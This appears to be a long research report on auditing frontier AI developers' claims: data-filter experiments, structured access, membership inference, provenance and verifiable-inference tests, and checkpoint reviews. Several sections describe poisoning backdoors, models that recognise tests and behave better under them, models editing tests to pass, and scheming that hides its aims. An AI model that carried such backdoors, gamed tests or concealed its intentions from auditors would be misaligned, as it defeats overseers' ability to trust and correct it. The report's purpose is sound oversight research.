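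To test the filter, the auditor trains pairs of small models, one on a sample of the developer's raw data and the other on the same sample after filtering. Everything else stays the same, including the number of training tokens, so the auditor has to top up the filtered data with more text that has passed the filter. The same design can test a data mix, by giving one model more code, for example, or a safety step in post-training, by applying it to only one model in each pair.

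Each comparison needs several random seeds. A seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, and changing it changes the result even when the recipe stays the same. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) found that the test accuracy of models with 1 billion parameters could have a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points between seeds. With that much variation and three seeds for each recipe, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a gap of less than 3 points could easily be luck.

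The auditor repeats the comparison at three or more model sizes to see whether the effect grows, shrinks or reverses. Two sizes are too few because a straight line fits any two points, so the auditor could not see whether a trend levels off or changes direction.

With models of 0.5, 2 and 8 billion parameters, 20 tokens per parameter and three seeds, the experiment takes 18 runs and about 5×10^22 FLOP. It costs roughly $70,000 at the example run's rates, nearly all of it for the largest models. The developer has to give the auditor the filter, including the threshold at which it rejects a document, and a sample of the data before filtering. Otherwise the auditor can only test a filter of its own, and the result may not carry over to the developer's.

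### How often small runs pick the better data

Magnusson and colleagues ran a very large version of this experiment, training 1,050 models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. The recipes differed in their sources, in how they removed duplicates and in how strictly they filtered for quality. For every pair of recipes, the team checked whether the one that did better in small models also did better at 1 billion parameters, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. The results at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better recipe in about 80 percent of the 300 pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

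Some of these errors come from differences between seeds, and others from crossovers, where one recipe leads in small models but another overtakes it at larger sizes. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight methods of fitting a curve across several sizes, which should in principle catch crossovers, but none did better than a simple comparison at one size with the same computing budget.

The choice of test also matters. Easy science questions gave reliable rankings with very little computing, while a test of yes-or-no questions gave almost no reliable rankings. Programming tests were useless at first because the small models hardly ever solved a problem. When the team measured the probability a model assigned to the correct solution, about 80 percent of the comparisons came out right. The same change did not make the mathematics tests useful. The study took about 820,000 chip-hours, or $1.6 million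 at $2 an hour, which is far too much for checking one claim. But the models are public, so an auditor can try a method on them before relying on it.

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that Magnusson and colleagues' design is flawed because it used the same settings for every recipe at a given model size. Each dataset has its own best settings, and a developer tunes a large run to the data it has chosen. Wang and colleagues completed more than 20,000 runs on 23 recipes, with models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and tuned the large models separately for each recipe. The learning rate mattered most. In one case, raising it slightly reversed the ranking of two versions of the same dataset, one of which had been deduplicated more strictly.

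Their explanation starts from a single optimizer step. With learning rate η, the step changes the loss on held-out text by about

−η (g_val · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg.

Here g is the gradient of the training loss (the direction in which that loss rises fastest), g_val is the gradient of the held-out loss, and H describes how the held-out loss curves. The first term reflects how closely the training text resembles the held-out text, as measured by the model's gradients. The second grows with the square of η, so at ordinary learning rates it can outweigh the difference between two datasets. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. With this change, the rank correlation between small and large models, which is 1 when the recipes rank in the same order at both sizes, rose from below 0.75 to above 0.92.

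The two studies disagree less than this suggests. If the scores follow a normal distribution, getting 80 percent of pairs right implies a rank correlation of about 0.8, close to what Wang and colleagues found at ordinary learning rates. A correlation of 0.92 implies about 88 percent, so even with the low rate, roughly one comparison in eight would be wrong. The low rate seems better suited to ranking datasets than to testing what a model knows, because a model trained so slowly learns much less. To test a filter, the auditor should tune the learning rate separately for the filtered and unfiltered data. Trying three rates at the two smaller sizes would add only about an eighth to the cost.

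Proxy models can also be too small to be reliable. In *Olmix* (2026), a study of how to choose data mixes, rankings from models with 30 million parameters had a correlation of about 0.90 with rankings at 1 billion, but for models with 1 million parameters the correlation was only 0.73.

All of these studies stop at 1 billion parameters. The example run used nearly 200,000 times as much computing as the largest models that Magnusson and colleagues trained, and a training choice may have a different effect at that scale.

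### When the effect changes with size

The effect of quality filters, which discard repetitive or badly written web pages, can reverse as models get larger. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared raw web text with five filtered versions of it. In models with 15 million parameters, four of the filtered versions outperformed the raw text no matter how long training lasted. In models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw text outperformed all five if training lasted long enough.

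An auditor with only the smallest models would have missed this reversal, but would probably still have been right about the example run, because the reversal takes more compute to appear as the amount of text grows. Mohri and colleagues project that for a web archive of 240 trillion tokens it would take about 10^30 FLOP, some 8,000 times the compute of the example run.

The best data mix changes more gradually with model size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that larger models do best with a greater share of knowledge-rich text and less mathematics and code. A mix that a developer chose well for a large model may therefore look slightly wrong when an auditor tests it on small ones.

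Some effects stay constant across model sizes only when measured in the right unit. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever it meets a certain phrase. In the main experiment, the misbehaviour was harmless gibberish. The researchers trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with three seeds per setting and 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, and gave the larger models proportionately more clean text. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every size, although those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016 percent for the largest.

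This exposes a weakness in the paired experiment, because the auditor trains on a sample. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter uses 0.4 percent of the example run's data. If an attacker had planted 250 documents in the full data, the sample would contain one of them on average, so the small model would behave normally even if the large one did not. Sampling preserves the share of each kind of text but not the number of documents, and poisoning seems to depend on the number. To test a developer's claim that its data cleaning catches planted documents, the auditor has to add the full number of harmless test documents to each small model's data.

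*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted behaviour survives realistic post-training, which Souly and colleagues did not. With the same amount of planted text at every model size, the attack succeeded after post-training at least once in 32 attempts on 13 percent of test prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 52 percent at 1.7 billion and 93 percent at 4 billion. An auditor who had tested only the smallest model would have concluded that clean post-training mostly removes the planted behaviour.

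### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested almost exactly the claim about biology text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on unfiltered data and some on data filtered to remove documents about biology with both peaceful and dangerous uses. At the example run's rates, each model would cost about $32,000 to train. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents.

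The filtered models scored much lower on questions about the removed topics. When they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Filtering caused no measurable loss of general knowledge. The team had to fix the test first, because always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original four-option questions. An auditor using those questions could have mistaken good guessing for dangerous knowledge.

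The filter therefore works at 6.9 billion parameters, but testing a single size cannot show a trend. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured a trend on a safer topic. They removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, then measured the loss on medical articles. At the largest size, removing medical documents raised the loss to what an unfiltered model reaches with a thirtieth of the compute. Removing individual medical tokens raised it to what an unfiltered model reaches with 1/7,000 of the compute. The second figure is rough, since the models spanned only about two orders of magnitude in compute and the estimate seems to depend on extrapolation. But both kinds of filtering had a larger effect as the models grew.

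Results from small models can also be used to predict the size of the effect. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld most of the training signal for single skills, such as naming a country's capital, and measured how much further a model's general loss had to fall before the skill appeared. Using models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters, they predicted this extra drop for six skills at 7 billion parameters, with an average error of 0.058 in loss.

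The same experiments show why a model may still learn what a perfect filter removes from its training data. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games without checks. When these models faced a check for the first time, they ranked the human player's actual move highest among the legal replies in about two-thirds of games, almost as often as models trained on the full data. They had learned much of the skill from the remaining games. A model could presumably learn some filtered-out biology in the same way.

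A filtered model can also catch up quickly. One of Marosi and Antal's 7-billion-parameter models was first trained on only 3 percent of the usual documents about the programming language Rust. When the researchers restored the full data, the model made up half its deficit with 2.1 percent of the tokens an unfiltered model had needed. In *DETER* (2026), a filtered model with about 1 billion parameters matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical articles after training on 100,000 tokens of them.

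O'Brien and colleagues found much stronger resistance in their filtered models, which withstood 300 million tokens of deliberate retraining on the missing topics. The difference may be partly due to the measure, since predicting medical prose is easier than answering hard questions about biology. But Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, showed on the same released models that the filter's advantage could disappear or reverse after changes that don't affect a model's answers. Their result casts doubt on how long the ignorance lasts, but not on the finding that the filtered models lacked the knowledge to begin with.

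Filtering therefore probably reduced the example model's knowledge of the removed topics, but by an uncertain amount. The largest filtered models in these studies have about 7 billion parameters, a seventieth of the example model's, and *DETER* warns that its results on medical text may not extend to hazardous capabilities or larger models. The developer's conclusion may also matter less than it seems, because O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still answer questions about the removed topics when given the relevant passage. A model with a search tool can often find that passage.

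### Whether the developer used the method

Even if the paired experiment shows that the filter works at every model size, with an effect that grows with size, it doesn't show that the developer ran the filter, because the auditor would get the same results if the developer had never run it.

A developer could sincerely believe its claim about filtering and still be wrong. The filter may have run on web pages but not on a purchased collection of journals, or an engineer may have set the threshold too high. A later training stage may have used unfiltered data, and because filtered models can catch up quickly, even a small amount might undo some of the filter's effect. Public statements give an auditor little to check. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed,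 how much they removed, how they removed it or how they judged the result.

Experiments on small models can indirectly help an auditor tell whether a developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data or let the model learn it and then suppressed it. The two kinds of model respond differently to further training. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a topic. After further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, the models with circuit breaking recovered the knowledge, while the filtered models did not. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, models that had never been taught a skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had learned it and then lost it.

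An auditor with permission to retrain the developer's model could look for the same slow recovery, but finding it would be only modest evidence of filtering. Marosi and Antal found little or no difference in recovery speed for one grammatical skill, and work by Rosati and colleagues suggests that recovery speed is easy to manipulate. Slow recovery would also be consistent with any other filter, or with data that contained little biology from the start. Confirming that this filter ran on these data requires examining the records of the run.

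### What small models cannot show

A paired experiment works only if the small models have the property in question to some degree. Rathi and Radford tried testing their smaller models on medical exam questions, but even the unfiltered models were too weak for the scores to mean anything. When the property is knowledge, the auditor can avoid this problem by measuring loss or the probability of the correct answer, as with the programming tests.

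Long-horizon agency, the ability to pursue a goal through hundreds of steps that depend on one another, has no obvious equivalent. O'Brien and colleagues tested no agents, and Hu and colleagues turned their models into only very simple ones. On a test that asked for shell commands, even their 4-billion-parameter models produced exactly the expected command only about 12 percent of the time. An auditor cannot use a model at that level to find out whether a safety step would keep working over a day of unsupervised work.

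A worse problem arises if the large model can detect when it is being tested. A small model that cannot distinguish a test from ordinary use will behave much the same in both, so a safety step that appears to work on it may really work on it. The same step might teach a much larger model that detects tests to behave well only during them, and the auditor could mistake the small model's result for evidence about the larger one.

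Filtering may also work differently on dispositions than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into harmful answers than unfiltered models, after both had gone through safety training. They suggest that filtering works on precise facts, which a model learns from a small number of documents, but not on tendencies such as toxicity, which require no precise knowledge. This is speculation, though it fits the results so far.

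If the developer says that it penalised deception during reinforcement learning and that the model is therefore honest, an auditor could apply the same penalty to an 8-billion-parameter model and find that it stops telling simple lies. This would be a fair test of the penalty's effect on simple lies, but it would give almost no information about whether the example run's model misleads its users during a long task. To find that out, the auditor has to test the finished model.

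## Testing the finished model under limited access

The finished model is stored on the developer's servers, and an auditor can test it only on terms the developer accepts. Few developers will hand over a copy, because the weights are expensive to produce (about $170 million in the example run) and nobody can take back a copy that leaks. The usual compromise is structured access, in which the auditor uses the model under set conditions but never receives the weights. Those conditions affect which claims the auditor can check. A claim that can't be checked from text answers alone may become checkable with token probabilities or with permission to retrain the model.

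### Levels of access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers keep their models behind cloud services instead of releasing them openly, so that they could control how people used the models and prevent unauthorised changes. Shevlane's main concern was misuse. Bucknall and Trager (2023) considered what outside researchers need. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites them among those who found current interfaces too shallow and inflexible for much research and evaluation.

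*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies the point to auditing. An auditor with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this access the minimum for an informative audit, which is compatible with its being insufficient for a rigorous one.

The table lists four levels, each of which adds to the one above it.

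| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can newly test |
|---|---|
| Text answers | How often the model succeeds at a task; which prompts lead to harmful behaviour |
| Token probabilities and raw reasoning | How likely an answer is when it is too rare to turn up in a sample; whether the model refused a task or tried and failed |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | What the model can do once its refusals are gone; how quickly it relearns a filtered topic |
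| Activations and weights in a secure environment | Whether internal signals contradict the model's answers; whether its weights resemble another model's |

Activations are the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it works. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels of access (black-box, grey-box and white-box) and puts fine-tuning in the highest. The table separates fine-tuning from access to the weights because a developer can offer one without the other. To fine-tune a model without access to the weights, the auditor sends training examples, the developer runs the training on its own servers, and the auditor then queries the altered model.

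Developers have reasons to withhold even token probabilities. The last layer of a language model turns a list of perhaps 16,000 numbers into a score for each of 100,000 or more possible tokens. The scores can therefore vary in only about 16,000 independent ways, and someone who collects enough of them can work out that number, which is the model's width. Charnock and colleagues list this kind of reverse engineering among the risks of grey-box access, but it would also give an auditor a useful check. A developer that understated the example model's size to lower its compute claim might have trouble explaining a width inconsistent with the size it reported.

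Most outside evaluators work near the top of the table, where access is most limited. Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that evaluators often get only text answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning, and technical information that they often can't verify. They usually have only days; Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, and it accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to their three levels of access. On their reading, text answers and minimal information count as best practice, though they would reserve that level for minor updates and low-risk models.

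The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that developers bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to give useful results, which leaves the choice of timing and depth to the developers. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed much more access, with evaluators working inside Anthropic and seeing roughly what its own risk teams see.

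### Showing that a capability is absent

Suppose the developer says that the example model cannot break into a company's network without human help. An auditor can disprove the claim by getting the model to do so once. Even a thousand failures would not prove it, because the model may have refused, lacked a tool or misunderstood a clumsy prompt. Elicitation is the work of removing such obstacles so that a test shows the best the model can do. A failed test shows only that this auditor's elicitation didn't bring out the capability.

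Even under fixed test conditions, failures only set an upper limit. If the model succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of seeing no success in n tries is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If a thousand tries all fail, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the success rate is below 0.3 percent. An attacker who can try 10,000 times might still succeed 30 times. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes 3 million tries without a success. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, those tries would cost $60,000 at 2,000 tokens each, but $30 million if each were an agent task of a million tokens. The developer could therefore support such a claim fairly cheaply for short answers, but for long tasks it would remain mostly a matter of judgement.

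Token probabilities let the auditor calculate how likely the model is to give a particular answer, even one it would give only once in a million tries, without ever seeing it do so. The auditor multiplies together the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Each calculation covers only one exact wording, though, and a dangerous answer may have countless wordings.

Other kinds of access make failures easier to interpret. Charnock and colleagues note that seeing a model's reasoning can help an auditor distinguish a refusal, or apparent underperformance, from a real limit on what the model can do. The developer can also switch off the safety filters and supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse, but the auditor then has to trust that this version is otherwise the same. An auditor with fine-tuning access doesn't have to take this on trust, because they can train the refusals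 out of the actual model themselves. These methods all take time, so a five-day limit can be as serious an obstacle as text-only access.

A more modest check on a behaviour claim is to repeat the developer's own tests. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors usually repeat only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Repetition can reveal mistakes in the original testing, or scores that depend heavily on the wording of a prompt. It is less useful for deciding which side of a threshold the model is on. On a test with 200 questions, a score of 48 percent has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the model could easily score above 50 percent on fresh questions of the same kind.

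### Awareness of being tested

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that the results of a black-box audit are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. That is true only if the model treats the auditor like any other user. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported in August 2026 that frontier models don't quite treat all users alike. Given the same tasks, the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company, and their reasoning was longer and more critical.

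The average effects were small. However, Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, and that newer ones no longer do. An auditor who searches the reasoning for signs of recognition may therefore miss it in the newer models, where it matters most.

The 3/n limit doesn't hold if the model recognises tests. A model that misbehaves in one conversation in a hundred, but never when it detects a test, will pass any number of detectable tests. With text access, an auditor can partly check for this by copying Transluce's design and comparing results between apparent users. If the model gives unsafe answers to 10 percent of prompts from one user and 12 percent from another, the auditor needs about 3,800 prompts per user to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The check can reveal a difference,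 but it can't show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test at all, because the auditor doesn't know which prompts avoid all suspicion.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample the model when it doesn't think anyone is looking. In practice this would mean reading real conversations. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use don't let an auditor anticipate new problems. Both points seem right to me as far as they go, 

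and an auditor would want both kinds of evidence: real conversations to learn how the model ordinarily behaves, and constructed tests for situations that haven't come up yet. With access to activations, the auditor can also look for an internal signal that separates tests from ordinary use, suppress it and see whether the behaviour changes. Such a signal may be hard to find, and suppressing it may disturb other things.

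### Why membership inference cannot settle data claims

A test of whether a particular document was in a model's training data is called membership inference. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the document, since models tend to predict text they have trained on slightly better. The trouble is that some documents are easy to predict anyway. A stronger method, LiRA, deals with this by training many reference models, some with the document and some without, and comparing the two groups:

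Λ = p(loss | trained with the document) / p(loss | trained without it).

A large Λ means that the audited model's loss looks more like that of the models that saw the document.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they mostly do not. But the early research was inconclusive because it relied on weak methods or on small models and datasets. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, therefore tried LiRA on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, training the reference models on more than 20 billion tokens. LiRA had limited success, with an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings. The AUC is the chance that the test scores a random document from the training data higher than a random document from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.

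At an AUC of 0.7, a test that wrongly flags 1 percent of outside documents will detect only about 6 percent of the documents the model trained on, if the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. The example run's auditor couldn't achieve even that result with LiRA, because ten reference models of the same size would cost $1.7 billion.

The auditor could pool weak evidence from thousands of documents, such as all the articles in a journal collection that the developer says it left out of training. Pooling makes a small difference in loss easy to detect, but the auditor still has to show that training caused it. That requires a false-positive rate, the chance that the test would flag the collection if the model had not been trained on it. Measuring this rate directly would take copies of the model trained without the collection. An easier substitute is to compare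 the collection with text that was certainly not in the training data, usually text published later. Newer articles differ in topic and wording, so the model's loss on them may differ for reasons unrelated to training. Pooling makes that difference easier to detect too, so the test can produce a tiny p-value even if the model was never trained on the collection.

The argument doesn't apply when someone chose the text at random in advance. A publisher could draw one of a thousand random strings by lot and put it on its web pages before the developer collects them. If the model never trained on that string, there is only a one in a thousand chance that it would assign it the highest probability of the thousand. The other 999 strings provide the fair comparison that ordinary documents lack. An auditor who arrives after the training run can't plant such a string.

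### Tracing a model through its data order

Developers already introduce suitable randomness when they shuffle their training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this randomness to test lineage claims. A model retains text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If the order was random, a model with no connection to the run should not show this pattern.

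The test has four steps:

1. The auditor takes a random sample of training sequences, with the position of each in the run.
2. The auditor obtains the probability that the model assigns to each sequence.
3. The auditor divides this by the probability from an unrelated model, to allow for some text being easier to predict.
4. The auditor calculates the rank correlation ρ between the results and the positions.

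For an unrelated model, ρ√n is approximately standard normal, where n is the number of sequences. The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but n can be large. With ρ = 0.01 and a million sequences, ρ√n is 10, and the probability of such a result by chance is about 10^−23. At 64 tokens per sequence, the test would use 64 million tokens and cost $640 at the price assumed earlier. Step 3 is optional, but it cuts the number of queries about tenfold.

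Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from two open families, Pythia and OLMo, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most 10^−8 for all but six of them. Three of the clearest failures were models that had lost much of their ability to predict text, so their makers had hidden the lineage only by damaging the model. Long further training weakened the signal but didn't erase it. The test could still detect the order of one OLMo model's first pass through the data after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, with a p-value below 10^−4. Larger Pythia models gave stronger signals than smaller ones, so the test may work on a model as large as the example run's, but nobody has published the test at that scale.

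The test also found an error in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use. The documentation says that duplicates were removed from the training data, but the model's probabilities showed no relation to the order of the deduplicated dataset. They matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10^−60. The model was presumably mislabelled. An outsider could find the error only because the project had published its data in order.

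A commercial developer is unlikely to disclose the order of all its training data, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles. They also show that the test can work with text answers alone, by estimating the probabilities from the model's predictions.

A dishonest developer poses a more serious problem. Kuditipudi and colleagues designed the test for a developer who suspects someone else of using its model and has no motive to falsify its own training order. In an audit, the company under suspicion supplies both the model and the order. It could measure the model's loss on a set of documents, list them so that those with lower loss tend to come later, and present the list as the training order, and the test would confirm this false order. The developer therefore has to give the auditor a commitment to the order before training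 begins, or let the auditor choose the random seed for the shuffle.

Even an honest positive result shows only that the model descends from the recorded run, not that it descends from that run alone. The developer might also have trained it on another model's answers. Comparing the two models' answers wouldn't settle this. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models with similar training data can resemble each other more than a model resembles its own derivative.

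### Checking which model is being served

An auditor who tested the example model in March may want to know in June whether customers are still getting it. The simplest check is to record many answers to a fixed set of prompts in March, send the same prompts through an ordinary customer account in June, and compare the two sets of answers statistically. If the March model answered "yes" to a question 60 percent of the time and the June model does so 55 percent of the time, detecting the change with 80 percent probability takes about 1,500 answers from each model. Spreading the test over many prompts makes it more likely that some will reveal a difference, and token probabilities provide more information per query.

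This would catch a careless or drastic substitution, such as a much smaller model. A slight change might go unnoticed, and a detected change doesn't show whether the developer replaced the weights or edited the hidden instructions that accompany each request. A deceptive developer could also recognise the auditor's account or prompts and route them to the tested model while giving everyone else a cheaper one.

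Fingerprints of the model's activations are far more sensitive. *TOPLOC* compresses activations into a short code that a checker can compare with its own calculation. In experiments, it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, without a false alarm. Another method, Activation-DiFR, needed only two output tokens to detect 4-bit quantization (storing the weights at low precision to save money) with an AUC above 0.999, according to MATS, a research training programme. But the checker needs the weights to repeat the calculation, so these methods suit an auditor in a secure environment rather than a customer.

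A zero-knowledge proof removes that requirement by letting the developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the weights used in it. The obstacle has been speed. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put the best such proofs at thousands of times slower than running the model. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much faster prototype, FlashProve, which the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare.

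With FlashProve, a developer first publishes a commitment to the model's exact weights, which takes about 39 minutes to compute and covers roughly 16 million requests (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). The developer can then produce a proof for each reply that the committed weights generated it. Anthropic tested the system on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 17 billion. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100.

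The work grows with the number of parameters each token uses, so a dense model takes much more work to check. The table scales Anthropic's figures to the example model, assuming proportional growth.

| | Llama 4 Maverick | Example model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 17 billion | 500 billion |
| Tokens proved per second on one H100 | 110 | about 4 |
| Chip time per 1,024-token request | 9 seconds | 4.6 minutes |
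| Cost per request at $2 an hour | $0.005 | $0.15 |

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving a reply takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as producing it, so no developer will want to prove all its traffic. But FlashProve can prove replies after the model has produced them, so an auditor can collect replies through ordinary accounts and then choose some at random to be proved. For Maverick, each proof is nearly 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. If the developer serves 1 percent of requests from another model, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such reply. At the example model's rate, those 300 proofs would cost about $45.

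The prototype isn't ready for this. It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, far too few for a long agent task, and Anthropic tested it on 4-bit weights. The team wrote the prototype's security guarantees as machine-checked proofs in the formal language Lean, but Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code agree. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it.

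Some alternatives need less computing but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that is faster but more likely to miss a cheat, which may be a sensible trade for an auditor who can check many replies. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes using security features in modern chips to certify that nobody has tampered with the software running on them. This adds little computing, but the auditor has to trust the chip's maker and assume that the developer, who physically holds the chip, hasn't broken its protections.

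A FlashProve proof connects a reply to a published commitment but not to anything earlier, so it would be just as valid if the weights had come from a run the developer never disclosed. The proof can settle an identity claim only if the auditor tested the model under the same commitment.

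## Examining checkpoints saved during training

The tests in the last section all examine the finished model. An auditor who can also test a series of checkpoints saved during training can find out when a behaviour arose, whether it later disappeared, and which stretch of training to search for its cause. Suppose the example run's model sometimes cheats on programming tasks by editing the tests that its code should pass. If the base model already did this, the behaviour probably comes from the pretraining data. If it first appears halfway through reinforcement learning, a badly written scoring program is a more likely cause. If it appears there and then disappears, someone needs to find out whether the developer fixed the fault or the model became better at hiding it.

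### Choosing the checkpoints and testing them

Suppose the example run's post-training takes 20,000 optimizer steps. A behaviour present for 5 percent of post-training lasts 1,000 steps, and evenly spaced checkpoints are sure to include one from that stretch only if they are at most 1,000 steps apart. That takes 21 checkpoints, counting the first and the last. With wider spacing, catching the behaviour is a matter of luck. If it lasts for a share b of post-training, starts at a random time, and the checkpoints are a larger share s apart, the chance that one of them falls inside it is about

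b / s.

If a behaviour is present for only 5 percent of a training run, checkpoints saved 10 percent of the run apart will miss it about half the time. When a checkpoint does have the behaviour, the auditor's tests still have to detect it. If it affects 2 percent of answers, the auditor needs about 150 answers from each checkpoint for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

Step counts can mislead because post-training has several stages, and 200 steps on chosen examples may change a model more than 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It therefore makes sense to add a checkpoint before and after each stage. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests testing when risk is likely to have increased, for example when a model in training passes the previous best on general capability benchmarks. This focuses testing on the points when risk is likely to be higher,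 but someone has to measure capability during the run.

Storage costs don't justify saving only a few checkpoints. At two bytes per parameter, the example model's weights take up one terabyte. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing 21 copies costs $420 a month, and storing a copy from every 50th step would cost about $8,000 a month.

The auditor then runs the same tests on every checkpoint, with the same prompts, tools and scoring, so that a change in the score can't come from a change in the test. The tests should also measure general ability, because a rise in cheating may only reflect a rise in skill. For example, a checkpoint that can't find the test file can't tamper with it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured, and concludes that no fixed set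 of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The auditor therefore also needs some freedom to explore beyond the fixed tests, especially at checkpoints where the trend in scores changes.

Some changes in score between neighbouring checkpoints are due to chance. With 300 answers per checkpoint and a score near 50 percent, the difference between two neighbours has a standard error of about 4 points. Ten tests on 21 checkpoints give 200 such comparisons, and about ten of them will look significant by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold. The auditor should repeat the test with fresh answers before drawing conclusions from any jump.

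If the jump is still there, the auditor can narrow it down by testing a checkpoint from the middle of the gap, then one from the middle of the half that contains the jump, and so on. With a checkpoint saved every 50 steps, five such tests reduce a 1,000-step gap to 50 steps, assuming the behaviour doesn't come and go within the gap. The auditor then has two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently and are separated by only a quarter of one percent of post-training. A developer might share the training data from those 50 steps even if it would never share all of it.

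### Apollo Research's case for looking at the whole run

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wants such work to become standard. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) defines a training-run assessment as an in-depth analysis of post-training, which may cover checkpoints, training data and the developer's responses to warning signs. The argument is about scheming, which means that a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend and deliberately hides its intentions or abilities. It runs roughly as follows:

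1. A scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and its reasoning is too opaque for anyone to work out what it would do in other circumstances.
2. A finished model may meet both conditions.
3. Earlier checkpoints of the same model may fail one of them, which would make scheming substantially easier to detect during training.
4. Developers have little commercial reason to look for scheming that doesn't show in the product, and outsiders have little reason to trust a developer's word that it looked.
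5. Outside auditors should therefore examine the training run.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third premise, which rests on the idea that a model has to work out a new strategy at length before it can use it smoothly. An early attempt to game the training process would leave traces in the model's written reasoning, and some attempts would be clumsy enough to fail. Further training would then penalize the clumsy attempts and shorten the reasoning. The developer may also help to hide the problem. If engineers respond to alarming reasoning by training on examples with nicer reasoning, the alarming kind will become rarer whether or not the model's aims have changed.

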